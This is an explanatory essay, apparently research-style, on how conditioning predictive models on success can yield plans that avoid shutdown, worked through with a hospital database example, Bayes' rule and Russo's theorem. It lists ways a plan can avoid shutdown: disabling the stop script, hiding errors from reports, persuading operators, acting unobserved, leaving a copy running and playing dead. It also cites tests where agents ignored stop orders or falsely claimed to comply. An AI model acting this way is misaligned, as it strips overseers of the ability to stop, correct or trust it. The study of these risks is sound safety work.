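# Shutdown-avoiding plans sampled from outcome-conditioned predictive models

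## Predictors, conditioning and the shutdown problem

A predictive model, or predictor, is a model trained to give the probability of events or sequences, such as rain tomorrow, a chess player's next move, or the next word of a document. It isn't trained to bring these about, but people can still use it for planning. A user describes a world in which some goal was achieved, the predictor predicts what people did in that world, and the user or a program carries out those steps in the real world. A predictor used this way is an outcome-conditioned predictor. Some of the steps it returns may keep people from switching the system off, even if the user didn't intend this and the predictor has no aims.

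### What a predictor does

The large language models behind today's chatbots start out as predictors. The first stage of training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the words that come next in an enormous body of text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare this with predicting what a camera will show. A language model's "camera" is the whole process by which documents are produced and collected, and a model that predicts its output well needs some representation of the world behind the documents. Whether language models really work this way is unsettled. Hubinger and colleagues list rival descriptions, from a loose bundle of heuristics to a deceptive agent, and consider the predictive one plausible for current models.

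A system trained to reach a goal is trained differently from a predictor. In reinforcement learning, the standard method, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more frequent. This favours whichever action earns the most reward, whereas training a predictor favours whatever usually happens in such a case. The difference shows up in extreme requests. The essay *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of asking for a lot of paperclips. The predictor's most likely continuation is that somebody buys them from a shop, not that a machine turns everything within reach into paperclips. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build a safety proposal on this distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, but they add that their guarantees do not preclude using the predictor as part of a system that acts.

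Conditioning a predictor means giving it a piece of information and taking the probabilities that follow. The information can be about a later time than the event being predicted. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. Similarly, conditioning on a project's success changes the probabilities of earlier events, including what the team did and whether anyone interfered.

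### Bayes' rule

Most of the argument uses one example, in which a hospital gives an AI system three weeks to move its patient records from an old database to a new one. Two operators monitor the logs and can press a button that stops the run immediately. The job succeeds if every record is in the new database by the end of the month. The system uses a predictor, which a program queries for what happens in worlds where the job succeeds. The program then executes the answer.

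Bayes' rule gives the probability of each plan in those worlds:

P(plan | success) = P(success | plan) × P(plan) / P(success)

The vertical bar means "given". P(plan) is the base probability, which the predictor gives the plan before conditioning on success. P(success | plan) is the chance that the job succeeds if the system follows that plan, and P(success) is the chance of success averaged over all the plans the predictor considers possible. Conditioning on success multiplies a plan's base probability by the ratio of its chance of success to that average.

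Suppose the predictor has learned from a hundred similar jobs, of which fifty succeeded. Twenty of the hundred began with a trial run on a copy of the data, and fifteen of those twenty succeeded. The base probability of a trial run is therefore 20%. Jobs with a trial run succeeded 75% of the time, against 50% overall, so conditioning on success multiplies that probability by 1.5, to 30%. The calculation is the same whether or not a trial run is a sensible or decent thing to do. Conditioning on success raises the probability of any feature that is more common among successes than among jobs in general, but a plan with a base probability of zero stays at zero however well it would have worked.

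The rule applies equally to single steps. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines the success-conditioned policy, which takes each action as often as it occurs among sequences that ended in success:

π₊(a | s) = P(action a | state s, success)

For a language model, the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Russo states the principle as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". Brun and Sun (2026) write the same update as a product in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. An action's new probability is its old probability times the chance of success after taking it, divided by the overall chance of success from that state.

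### Three ways of asking for success

One way to condition a predictor on an outcome is to add a label to its training data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the decision transformer, a sequence model that uses the same architecture as language models but learns from recorded behaviour. Its label is based on the return, the total reward over a whole sequence of actions. Each record becomes a repeating series of three entries: the return-to-go (the reward still to come from that point on), what the system observed, and what it did. The model learns to predict the recorded action from the entries before it. No part of the method estimates how good an action is or searches for a better one.

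To choose actions, the user specifies a desired return, such as 1 for success where 0 means failure. The model outputs an action consistent with that return, a program executes it and subtracts any reward received from the target, and the loop repeats. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with finding the shortest path through a graph. The training data contain only random walks, but conditioning on a high return can produce a short path. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* gives the example of a decision transformer trained on humans playing a video game. It imitates typical play when given no condition, but plays like a human who gets a high score when conditioned on a high score.

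Later researchers have changed much of the models' design but kept the label's role. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, showed that only the latest return-to-go matters for the next action. Earlier labels differ from it only by rewards already received, which in the standard setting carry no further information about what to do. In the hospital, then, the user can make the whole request for success by setting one number.

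Developers can also do without labels by discarding the failures. Language model developers do this in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where they sample many outputs, discard the poor ones and continue training on the rest. Brun and Sun point to robots that fine-tune on their own successful practice sessions. Russo shows that the model which best predicts the actions in the successful records is exactly the success-conditioned policy, so conditioning on a label of 1 and training only on records labelled 1 target the same action probabilities. In practice, a user can change a label when using the model, whereas filtering makes success the default, so nobody has to request it.

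With a language model, the condition can be a sentence. The user writes "the project succeeded; here is how" and lets the model continue. Hubinger and colleagues treat a prompt of this kind as conditioning on those words existing somewhere in the world. They conclude that a user can condition only on what the model's "camera" could record, not on the facts. The hospital's prompt therefore conditions on the existence of a document reporting success, which could exist because the report is true or because a manager was overoptimistic.

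The same gap exists for labels and filters, because a label records the output of a scoring procedure and a filter keeps whatever a grader passed. Hubinger and colleagues warn against planning directly with a predictor for this reason. A planner that always picks the action whose predicted footage shows the most happy humans may end up with humans who only look happy on camera.

### Why a press of the button usually means failure

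If the operators press the button on day nine, some records are still in the old database and the job will usually have failed. A run can still succeed if the press comes after the last record has moved, or if a human team takes over and finishes in time, but these cases are rare enough that hardly any successful runs will contain a press. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, make the point with games: a system trained towards some objective in an open-ended game will probably avoid actions that end the game, because afterwards it can no longer affect its reward.

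Success is therefore strong evidence that nobody stopped the run, but much weaker evidence about why. The work may have gone well and given the operators no reason to intervene, they may have missed a reason to intervene, or they may have pressed the shutdown button and found that it did nothing. Conditioning on success raises the probability of all these histories. How much each one gains depends on its prior probability and how reliably it led to a finished job.

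Most of the writing on this subject concerns agents with goals. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) posed the shutdown problem for an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function, which scores outcomes numerically. For almost any such function, the agent scores higher if it keeps running, so it has an incentive to prevent shutdown. They tried giving the agent a separate score for shutting down when someone presses a shutdown button. The agent gains by preventing the press if that score is too low, or by causing it if the score is too high.

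In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) defines the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must give something up to do so. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the motive: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

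Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the danger has not been established. He considers any request to shut down, instead of the button, and objects that an agent may have many goals at once. Some of them, such as respect for what people want, could conflict with staying switched on, so showing that self-preservation helps with one goal does not show that it helps with the whole set.

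Both the theorems and this objection depend on an agent's preferences, so neither applies directly to a predictor without preferences. But stopping a task partway usually leaves it unfinished, whether or not the system has preferences. Thorstad's point also has a counterpart in how success is defined. If the hospital counted a run as successful whenever the system either finished or stopped promptly on request, a press of the shutdown button would no longer imply failure, and conditioning on success would favor shutdown-avoiding plans much less.

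### Forms of shutdown avoidance

Oversight is the ability of authorised people to see what a system is doing and to correct or stop it. Shutdown avoidance is any step that lowers the chance of being stopped by acting on the switch, on the overseers or on what they know. In the hospital it could take these forms, roughly from crude to subtle:

- The plan disables the button. One of its steps removes the operators' permission to run the stop script, say. Soares and colleagues list disabling the shutdown code and physically blocking the button, and Thornley adds cutting people off from the power source.
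- The plan hides information. The transfer corrupts a few hundred records and the daily report leaves them out, so the operators have no reason to press. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, a set of test scenarios in which a simulated human hands an AI agent a decision about its own shutdown, replacement or restriction, call this the covert form. It includes misstating results and claiming actions the agent never took.
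- The plan persuades the operators. The means run from argument and pleading to promises, threats and outright manipulation.
- The plan finishes before anyone can react, for instance by scheduling the irreversible part of the transfer for a night when nobody is watching.
- The plan leaves a copy running. The operators press the button, the original stops, and a second process on another machine carries on. Gunter and colleagues describe a system that behaves exactly as its designers want until it can copy itself to a server outside their control. They also describe "playing dead", where a system enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can return.

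The boundary between shutdown avoidance and acceptable behavior is not sharp. Good work also makes shutdown less likely, because it gives the operators no reason to stop the run, but they remain able to stop it. Giving the operators a truthful argument for letting the job continue is also compatible with oversight, provided they can still refuse. Speed is the hardest to classify, because fast work is usually desirable and becomes avoidance only when the plan depends on the overseers having no time to respond.

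Current AI agents show several of these. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) came close to the stop-button case by inserting an order to stop into recorded coding sessions and giving the agent a way to check that the order was genuine. Across seven models, the share of responses that failed to comply was 0.8%, 1.4% or 3.6%, depending on the source of the tasks. When ordered to stop because its budget was nearly spent, one of the models, Kimi K3, responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Zhang and colleagues found some form of self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes across 15 models, in scenarios largely built to provoke it. In 43% of those cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but, according to the log, had never taken the step it promised or claimed. These agents have all had extensive training beyond prediction, so the figures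 show that such behavior occurs in practice, but not how often it would appear in plans sampled from a predictor.

For such plans, the two factors in Bayes' rule can work against each other. Disabling the button may well make the hospital's job more likely to finish, and to that extent conditioning on success favours disabling it. But hardly any database team has ever done this, so its base probability is low. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* relies on this rarity when it counts resistance to being turned off among the novel behaviours that models imitating human records are less likely to show. Whether a predicted plan contains such a step depends on both its base probability and how much conditioning raises it.

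## Whose shutdown is avoided when the predictor has no goals

A plan that disables the hospital's stop button keeps something running, but that something isn't the predictor. People could stop any of three things in this case:

- The predictor is a large file of numbers on a server. It runs for long enough to answer the program's query, and the hospital could delete it afterwards without affecting the job.
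- The described agent is whoever does the work in the predicted world. Here it is probably a team of database engineers, and a manager in that world could cancel their project.
- The executing system is the program that carries out the steps in the real hospital, using real permissions. The operators' button stops this program.

Suppose the predicted engineers suspend the stop script for the weekend of the transfer because a false alarm ruined an earlier attempt. This is a reasonable precaution for them, since anyone who wants them to stop can phone them. But when the program executes the same step, the operators lose their only way of stopping it. The engineers weren't trying to protect a program, and the predictor only produced a probable account of what engineers do. The plan still protects the program from shutdown, and would do so even if the hospital had deleted the predictor as soon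 as it produced the plan.

A predictor with no goal of staying on can still return a plan that keeps another system on. The case for goal-free prediction is mostly about the predictor itself, where it is fairly strong.

### The Scientist AI predictor

The most developed proposal for a predictor without goals is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents. They divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and claim that people risk losing control of a system only if it has all three. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have no goals, and to do nothing except report probabilities. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a chess program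 that prefers winning is goal-directed, and so is a classifier whose developers give one class double weight, but a classifier that only learns accurate probabilities is not.

The predictor at the centre of the design takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, which is building the system, gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with a probability of 0.05. An ordinary language model predicts text, so it also learns how the writers of that text pursue their goals. To prevent this, LawZero plans to relabel the data before training. It would label measurements, proofs and the results of running code as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that a certain person made a certain claim. The predictor would then have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. In *The Scientist AI*,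 Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would start repeating the claims, whereas a predictor trained on relabelled data would learn about the people who make them.

The other main ingredient is consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues (2026) define as training that never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause. This covers the training objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its score depends only on how close its probabilities come to those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data. It can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of releasing its own answers.

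LawZero explains the difference with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict how Brazil will do. The player can guarantee a correct forecast by predicting a defeat and then throwing the game. Someone scored only on matches already played can't gain from doing this. Similarly, whether the hospital's operators press the button has no effect on how training scored the predictor, so training did not reward answers for keeping the button unpressed.

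Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. They consider every way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities as they were, such as reversing the results of future coin tosses. Training is consequence-invariant if no such swap changes how likely any update is:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here Qₜ is the predictor at training step t, σ is the swap and ν is the probability that training moves from one predictor to the next. A predictor can have the same symmetry. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what this rules out with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line at each tick. The published forecast sets the odds of each move, so any forecast between 25% and 75% turns out to be accurate. An accurate forecaster could therefore steer the marker in either direction. But a predictor with the symmetry has to treat the two sides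 of zero as mirror images, so it can't steer the marker towards +10, for example, from every starting point. Bengio and colleagues note that it could still steer the marker towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. They also say that the property is hard to test by looking at a system's answers.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are the most plausible way for an honest predictor to end up steering events. For example, a model might predict that a stock will fall, leading its users to sell and the price to fall. If several forecasts would each come true once published, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give. Hubinger and colleagues, who give the stock example, worry that a model might come to favour whichever forecast makes the world most predictable. In the Scientist AI, ordinary program code outside the predictor makes this choice, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

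Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest a rule that would bar the predictor's users from asking about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. The hospital's query would break this rule because it is about what a team did.

### What the 2026 theorem covers

Even if training never rewards steering, it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper limits the chance of this. The designers first choose a harmful event. One of the paper's examples is escape from human oversight, which includes copying the system to an outside server and persuading operators to disable monitoring. A guardrail, which is a check that withholds answers with too high a predicted risk, screens what the predictor releases. The predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that get through raise the log-odds of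 the harmful event (the logarithm of its odds) by more than a set threshold, compared with releasing no answers at all. The theorem then holds at every step of training:

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal answers. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C × R, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R.

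The conclusion therefore depends on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only for scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors may well be far from independent, since thousands of them could come from a single mistaken belief, such as that suspending a stop script is always harmless. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, which is that harmful predictors can be much less rare if training barely penalises the harmful errors. The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant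 training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors. In practice, nobody can compute either number directly.

The theorem covers misalignment that arises inside a single predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, several predictors interacting, and agents that people build on top of a predictor. It also measures harm by the ideal reasoner's probabilities, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

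The hospital's program falls under the exclusion for agents. A perfectly honest predictor would assign the correct probability to the engineers' step of suspending the stop script, and the program would carry out that step unless a guardrail caught it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how a user could turn the predictor into an agent this way, even inadvertently, by building a system that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then does it. They also warned that requests for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals (subgoals, such as staying switched on, that help with almost any other goal), because sampling highly probable plans might resemble maximising a reward.

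### Whether use makes an agent

When a summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* appeared on the online forum LessWrong, commenters disagreed about how much this route undermines the proposal. One critic thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. For example, a model that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once somebody treats its outputs as moves, even though the model hasn't changed. The critic also doubted that each question has only one acceptable answer, because several models of the world might fit the data equally well, and a superintelligent system could choose among them without anybody noticing.

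A defender replied that the danger depends mainly on how the system is trained. At one extreme, developers train a system on a company's stock price, with many actions per second over several years, and almost certainly get a powerful agent. At the other, the training score depends on the outputs themselves and not on what they cause. Reinforcement learning on today's language models lies in between. Another commenter accepted this but added that the less agentic method may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power may itself make the system more agentic. Nobody in the exchange knew how to work out the net effect.

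The discussion then turned to a stronger claim, that either nobody acts on a predictor's answers or the predictor is as much an agent as any other system. The defender rejected this, arguing that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent them. An agent's output therefore has to change with what people intend to do about it, while a predictor's answer depends only on what is true. The defender granted that a feedback loop with the environment could easily produce dangerous agency, but considered a predictor that outputs a plan much less worrying. The other side thought this plausible but not certain. One commenter raised the case of someone who asks what code to put into a robot and then puts it in.

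### A plan that nobody reads

The hospital can do the same thing with a program that sends one query, receives a plan for the full three weeks and runs it without anybody reading it. If the plan suspends the stop script, the critic is right about the result, because the hospital now has a system that works towards a goal and that the operators can't stop. The goal came from the query and the ability to act came from the program, so it makes little difference to the operators that the predictor had neither.

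The defender's point matters more if somebody reads the plan before it runs. Suppose the hospital announces that operators will review any step involving the stop script. An agent determined to finish the job would have a reason to disguise that step. A predictor prompted for what engineers did on earlier jobs still outputs the same plan, with the step visible, so an operator can remove it.

The advantage also depends on the question. The program queries the model about worlds in which this job succeeds, rather than about earlier jobs, and those worlds include the hospital's review. If operators reject every plan that visibly touches the stop script, such plans seldom lead to a finished job. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success then favours plans that pass the review, including any in which that step is hard to spot. The answer is still true, but it now changes with what people intend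 to do about it, which the defender treated as the mark of an agent. This selection comes from the conditioning rather than from training. Its effect could be small if hidden steps are very rare to begin with, and researchers disagree about how common dangerous steps are among successful plans.

The defender seems right that feedback loops are more dangerous than fixed plans. Suppose the program sends the predictor a new log every morning and asks for the next step. On day nine the log includes an operator's request to stop. The predictor now has to predict the next step in worlds where this request arrived and the job still succeeded, and in most of those worlds the request didn't stop the work. A loop can therefore find a way around each new attempt to intervene, whereas a fixed plan contains only the steps and contingencies it started with. But one early step in a fixed plan may be enough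 to lock the operators out. A plan can also set up a loop of its own. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how cancer can be cured and receiving a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to cure it.

### When another AI wrote the predicted plan

So far the described agent has been a team of engineers, who gain nothing from a disabled button. It could also be an AI system with an interest in its own survival. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a major danger of using predictors, even if the predictor has no goals. They expect a pure predictor to do something like turning the world into a supercomputer only if it is predicting an agent that would.

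The better a result is, the more likely it is that an AI produced it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect when they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, continue an article on the future of AI. The model ended with a line crediting the article to "an AI writer". It had received training beyond prediction, which may have influenced that line.

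The worrying case is a request for something that people would hardly ever manage, such as a full solution to AI alignment within a year. The predictor has to compare unlikely explanations, and one is that a deceptive AI wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(AI | result) / P(people | result) = [P(result | AI) / P(result | people)] × [P(AI) / P(people)]

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a world that already contains a hostile AI, and that AI could certainly produce the result the predictor is conditioned on. If people would otherwise achieve the result half the time, the AI produced it in about 0.2% of the worlds where it occurs. If people would achieve it once in 10,000 attempts, the figure is about 91%. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that when we condition on anything less likely than the existence of such an AI, we should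 expect to get that AI's output. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent and has never seen such an AI in its training data. A human researcher doing their best to write what a hostile AI would write would also be a bad source of advice.

The hospital's job is routine enough that an ordinary AI coding agent is a much better explanation for its success than a hidden superintelligence. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, such agents occasionally kept working after a genuine order to stop. If the predicted author is one of these agents, its plan might include starting a second copy of itself on a backup server. The hospital's program executes the plan in the author's place, so the program would start a copy of itself instead.

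Relabelling the training data keeps the predictor from imitating an AI by default, but it doesn't remove this problem. The hospital has asked what the successful party did, and an accurate answer includes whatever that party did to stay running. The engineers suspended the stop script for their own convenience and had no reason to hide it. An AI author might have chosen its steps to prevent shutdown, and might also have chosen steps its overseers would miss.

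## How asking for success changes the probability of disabling the switch

Conditioning on success can leave the probability of disabling the hospital's stop button almost unchanged, or raise it from 1% to 99%. The size of the change depends on how rare disabling the button was before conditioning and how often jobs succeed without disabling it.

### The formula and its limits

For a single action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy as follows, where π₀ is the base probability, Q is the chance of success after the action, and V is the chance of success from that state, averaged over all the actions:

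π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Conditioning on success makes an action more likely if its Q is above V and less likely if it is below. Since Q can't exceed 1, conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. If half of all jobs succeed, it can at most double the probability of any step. If one job in a thousand succeeds, some steps could become up to a thousand times more likely.

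Brun and Sun prove that repeating the update converges on the best policy that uses only actions with some initial probability, so an action with a base probability of zero stays at zero. However, language models and decision transformers usually turn their raw scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every option a nonzero probability. The base probability of disabling the switch will therefore normally be small but not zero, unless a program removes that action from the list of options.

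Q also depends on what the recorded agents usually do next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the recorded players choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond play two more, so Q for the opening move is 1/4 for a diamond and 1/2 for a heart. Conditioning on a win therefore lowers the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/2 to 1/3, even though a diamond is the best opening move.

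Disabling the switch could become less likely for the same reason. Suppose that removing the operators' permission to run the stop script sends them an alert. They then stop the job by other means unless somebody has also silenced the alert. If few of the people in the records who removed the permission also silenced the alert, removing the permission usually led to failure, so conditioning on success makes removing it less likely. The two steps together might work very well, but the predictor estimates the first step's chance of success from everyone who took it, most of whom never took the second. Douglas and colleagues prove that this effect disappears in the limit if developers keep retraining the model on its own successful attempts.

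### When operators stop half the jobs, or nearly all of them

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 jobs, the program disables the button 1% of the time. A job that nobody stops succeeds 80% of the time. Pressing the button always makes the job fail unless the program has disabled the button.

If the operators stop half of the jobs that have a working button, they stop 4,950 of the 9,900 jobs in which the program leaves the button alone, and 3,960 of the remaining 4,950 succeed. The program disables the button in the other 100 jobs, and 80 of those succeed. So 80 of the 4,040 successes, or about 2%, include disabling the button. In the formula, Q is 80% for disabling the button and 40% for leaving it alone, and V is 40.4%, so asking for success raises the probability of disabling the button from 1% to 1.98%.

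Now suppose the operators let only 1 in 8,000 jobs of a certain kind run, perhaps because each would take the emergency department's records offline for a day. The success rate without disabling the button falls to 0.01%, so the 9,900 jobs that leave it working produce only about one success. The 100 jobs with a disabled button still produce 80. About 80 of the 81 successes therefore involve disabling the button, and conditioning on success raises the probability of disabling it from 1% to about 99%.

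Disabling the button is equally rare and equally effective in these two cases. Only the success rate of jobs with a working button differs. The 80% in fact cancels out of the calculation. If r is the chance that the operators let a job with a working button run, conditioning on success multiplies the odds of disabling by 1/r:

| Jobs with a working button that the operators let run | Probability of disabling, before conditioning | Probability of disabling, after conditioning |
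|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 99 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1% | 98.8% |

The base probability of disabling the button matters as much as how often operators let jobs run. If they let 1 job in 8,000 run, asking for success raises a base probability of 1% to about 99%, but it raises a base probability of one in a million to only about 0.8%. For a database team, a base probability of 1% is probably too high.

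These cases suggest that the most dangerous requests are for outcomes that the overseers would nearly always prevent. A user might not recognize such a request. The hospital's program conditions only on the job having succeeded, so the request looks the same whether the operators would have stopped half of the attempts or almost all of them.

### Russo's theorem

Russo measures how much the choice of action matters with a quantity he calls action-influence. It is the variance of Q across the actions in a state, with each action counted according to its base probability, divided by the square of V:

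I(s) = Var[Q(s, a)] / V(s)²

In Russo's example, a player chooses between two slot machine arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the recorded player picks each arm half the time, the action-influence is 0.0001. Conditioning on success then shifts the player only slightly towards the better arm and raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always pulling the better arm would raise it by a hundred times as much. In the hospital example, action-influence is about 0.01 when the operators stop half of the jobs and about 97 when they let 1 in 8,000 run.

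Russo proves that action-influence is exactly equal to two other quantities at every state. One is the expected gain in success from switching to the new policy for a single step, as a proportion of V. The other is the distance between the old and new policies, which he measures with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π₊, π₀) = Σ (π₊ − π₀)² / π₀

The sum is over all actions. In the hospital example, which involves only one choice, the success rate rises from 40.4% to 40.8% when the operators stop half of the jobs, a relative gain of about 1%. When they stop nearly all of the jobs, it rises from 0.81% to 79%, a gain of about 97 times the original rate.

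The main theorem connects success conditioning to trust-region methods, reinforcement learning methods that look for the largest improvement within a limited distance of the current policy. They need the limit because estimates from old behaviour become unreliable once the new behaviour is very different. Russo shows that success conditioning exactly solves a problem of this kind, although nobody poses the problem explicitly. Among all policies within a certain chi-squared distance of the base policy, the success-conditioned policy has the highest estimated success rate. The allowed distance equals the action-influence summed over the states that successful records pass through.

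At first, a limit on chi-squared divergence seems reassuring for rare actions such as disabling a button. The divergence divides by π₀, so moving probability onto a rare action uses much of the allowed divergence. With a limit of 1, an action with a base probability of one in a million could rise to a probability of only about 0.1%. The same limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of distance between policies, would let it rise to about 9.5%.

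But the allowance in success conditioning depends on the data, and it grows when a rare action has a far higher success rate than the common ones. With an allowance of 0.01, an action that starts at 1% can rise to at most 2%, while with an allowance of 97 it can rise to 99%. These are the probabilities of disabling the button in the two cases, so the trust region is always just wide enough for the update that Bayes' rule requires.

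Russo calls success conditioning "conservative" because exact conditioning never lowers the success rate and hardly changes the policy when the choice of action has little effect on success. An update can be conservative in this sense and still weaken oversight. When the operators stop nearly every job, raising the probability of disabling the button to 99% counts as conservative, because the success rate rises and the policy changes no more than that gain justifies.

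Developers can use the theorem as a diagnostic by calculating the distance between the policies. This only requires comparing their probabilities along existing successful records, without running the new policy. A very large distance would be a sign that some rare step has become decisive, which seems worth investigating before letting a program act. However, the distance is the same whether that step is disabling the button or a clever database trick. Even when the distance is small, the chance of disabling the button could still be 2%, which may be far too high for a hospital.

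### The Shutdown Game

The most optimistic treatment of the low-probability case is a forum post by Raymond D (2024), *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the post's Shutdown Game, Player 1 tries to get a high score in an Atari game. Player 2 is a supervisor who has a 1% chance per game of pressing a button that sets Player 1's reward to zero and stops it from acting. Player 1 can disconnect the button at any time, in addition to making its usual move.

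Disconnecting the button has no downside and removes a small risk, so the best policy is to do it immediately, and Raymond D expects ordinary reinforcement learning to find that policy. A decision transformer could behave differently. If the recorded players rarely disconnected the button, then high-scoring players rarely did so either, and a model asked for a high score will usually leave the button connected. In the first row of the table above, which has the same 1% chance of a press, conditioning raises the probability of disabling the switch only from 1% to 1.01%. This result, which Raymond D calls modest and entirely dependent on the training data, shows that a model can learn to play well without also learning to resist shutdown.

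In the replies to *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, one commenter changed the game so that Player 2 might press the button at every step, and then asked for a score far above any in the records. If the chance of a press is 1% at each step, a player who leaves the button connected gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but gets through 1,000 steps in about one game in 23,000. If a score takes 1,000 steps to reach, almost every player who reaches it will have disconnected the button, even if only 1% of players ever do. The commenter concluded that decision transformers will seldom deal with rare threats but can learn to deal with rare bottlenecks. A button that stops the player half the time is closer to a threat, while one that stops the player 7,999 times out of 8,000 is a bottleneck.

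Raymond D replied with another example, in which 99% of players begin by slapping a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them. Half of the survivors win, as do half of the players who never touched the button. Slapping the button lowers a player's chance of winning, but about 99% of winners did it, so a model asked for a win will almost always do it too. Raymond D argued that the model predicts what winners do rather than what makes winning more likely. The commenter agreed that a simple win-or-lose signal would produce ordinary winning play.

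Raymond D and the commenter still disagreed about scores that nobody has ever reached. For these scores, the recorded success rate is zero for every action, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and the answer depends on how the model extrapolates. The commenter thought that a model which generalised well would infer that such a score required disconnecting the button, and expected people to ask for unprecedented outcomes, by chance or on purpose. Raymond D was unsure how models extrapolate, but suspected that a model might represent the benefit of disconnecting the button but still not do it, because the action was so unlikely to begin with. Both positions are consistent with the formula. A low base probability of disconnecting the button is good protection only while ordinary play has a reasonable chance of reaching the target.

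Raymond D conceded that small chances add up over many steps. If a model has a 0.1% chance of disconnecting the button at each of 100 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In the hospital, a program that makes hundreds of small decisions over three weeks has hundreds of chances to suspend the stop script. The relevant base probability is therefore the chance that the plan suspends the script at any point.

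The suggested remedy was to lower the temperature, which makes a model's likelier outputs even more likely. At a temperature of one half, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the only two options are disabling the button and leaving it alone, this lowers a 0.1% chance of disabling it at each step to about one in a million, and the total chance over 100 steps from 9.5% to 0.01%. But when the operators let 1 job in 8,000 run, disabling the button is already the likelier option, so the same setting raises its probability from 98.8% to above 99.9%.

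Raymond D also expected the example to fail if Player 2 needed two successive actions to shut Player 1 down. The post doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that V in the formula is low after the first of these actions, because a player whose button is still connected will probably lose. Conditioning can then raise the probability of disconnecting the button much more than it could at the start of the game.

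### Luck and disabling

When the operators stop half of the jobs, about 98% of the successes had a working button that nobody pressed. Conditioning on success raises the chance that a job with a working button avoids a press from 50% to 100%. The predicted successes therefore come mostly from operators leaving the button unpressed and only slightly from disabling it.

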